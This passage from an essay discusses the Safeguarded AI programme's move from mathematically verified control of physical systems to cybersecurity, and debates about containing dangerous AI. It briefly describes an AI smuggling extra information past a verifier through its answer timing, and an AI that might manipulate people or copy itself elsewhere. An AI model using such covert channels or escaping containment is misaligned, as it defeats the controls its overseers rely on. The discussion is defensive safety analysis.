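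This idea is attractive because the proof needs no model of human psychology. One practical problem, which a commenter pointed out, is that an AI might send extra information through how long it takes to answer. If it can reply at any of 60 different seconds, its choice adds almost 6 bits. The factory could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

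A unique answer can also be harmful if the requirements are wrong. If nobody wrote down a temperature limit, the cheapest schedule might overheat the tank, and the proof of uniqueness would still be valid. The method works only for tasks with precise requirements, and another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that is. Writing an essay and giving advice are excluded, because there are always many acceptable ways to do them.

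### How the British programme changed course

Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Dalrymple set up, originally planned to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees. It has since moved in several steps towards software.

In November 2025 the Safeguarded AI programme dropped its machine-learning strand, which would have funded a team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial AI would soon be able to do much of what the team was meant to develop. He told colleagues that they would probably choose no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside to its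 work on modelling and proof tools.

ARIA then cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. On its programme page, it again gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. The physical projects were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a chatbot. This plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might keep dangerous AI off the open market, which ARIA says events have disproved. The physical projects already under way were to continue to their scheduled end.

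In the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, adds that governments are now less likely to agree in time on a rule that powerful AI must work through verified gatekeepers. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient instead. It starts with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and HACMS had already shown that the method can work. Dalrymple had also said that results come faster in information technology. His favoured first project was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. (Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.)

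By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

No stated reason for the change was that physical systems had proved too hard to model, and the thesis still lists grids, medical devices and aircraft among its later targets. But the programme's main demonstrations will now be about software, where the gap between model and world is smallest. Even if all eight projects succeed, we will learn little from them about whether anyone can write an adequate model of a city's electricity use.

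The thesis also has a more modest aim for scientific models, such as those of epidemics, climate or the economy. Ammann writes that it may be necessary to verify their consistency instead of their correctness, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. Suppose an epidemic model divides a town of 10,000 people into healthy, infected and recovered. Verifying consistency could then mean having a program prove that the three groups always add up to 10,000, and that the part of the model that predicts hospital admissions uses the same infection rate as the rest. The program can't prove that the infection rate is right, so a model with double the true rate would pass.

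This kind of check would catch mistakes, especially in a large model that many people and AI agents have edited. But a health minister who used the model to decide whether to close schools would still have to ask epidemiologists how good its numbers were.

### Feasible in one place, important in another

In his comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about general AI when arguing that it is important. He finds this just as frustrating when the two arguments come from different advocates, as they often do.

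Ammann's post explains how she thinks the two are connected, though it doesn't answer this comment directly. She has in mind AI that is too dangerous to talk to freely, because it might manipulate people, copy itself onto other computers or improve itself. It also can't discover new laws of physics by calculation alone; an AI that could might cause harm through effects that no world model includes. She wants to contain such an AI and use it for many narrow jobs, each with its own model and specification, but she doesn't claim to make it safe in everything it does. Some of those jobs, such as writing secure software for water supplies, would also make it harder for other AI systems or criminals to do damage.

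Her case is strongest for defence. If a firewall provably rejects every unauthorised message, it rejects them whether they come from a teenager or a superhuman AI, and nobody needs a model of the attacker's mind. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint overlooks this connection between a closed domain and general AI. Another commenter adds that better security could stop a hostile government from stealing a laboratory's most powerful model.

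But a secure firewall doesn't make the AI itself safe. An attacker who can't get past it may attack a water company that hasn't installed it. One critic in the same discussion would welcome better software security but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". That seems too strict, since making attacks harder reduces the harm an AI can do. Still, the claim that secure software reduces harm is smaller than the original proposal's claim, which was about the AI's outputs.

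The idea of many narrow applications also depends on people choosing to use them. A grid operator has good reasons to put a verifier between an AI and the grid. But someone who wants quick advice, or a program that will do whatever they ask, can use an ordinary chatbot with no verifier, which may run on the same AI model as the grid operator's system.
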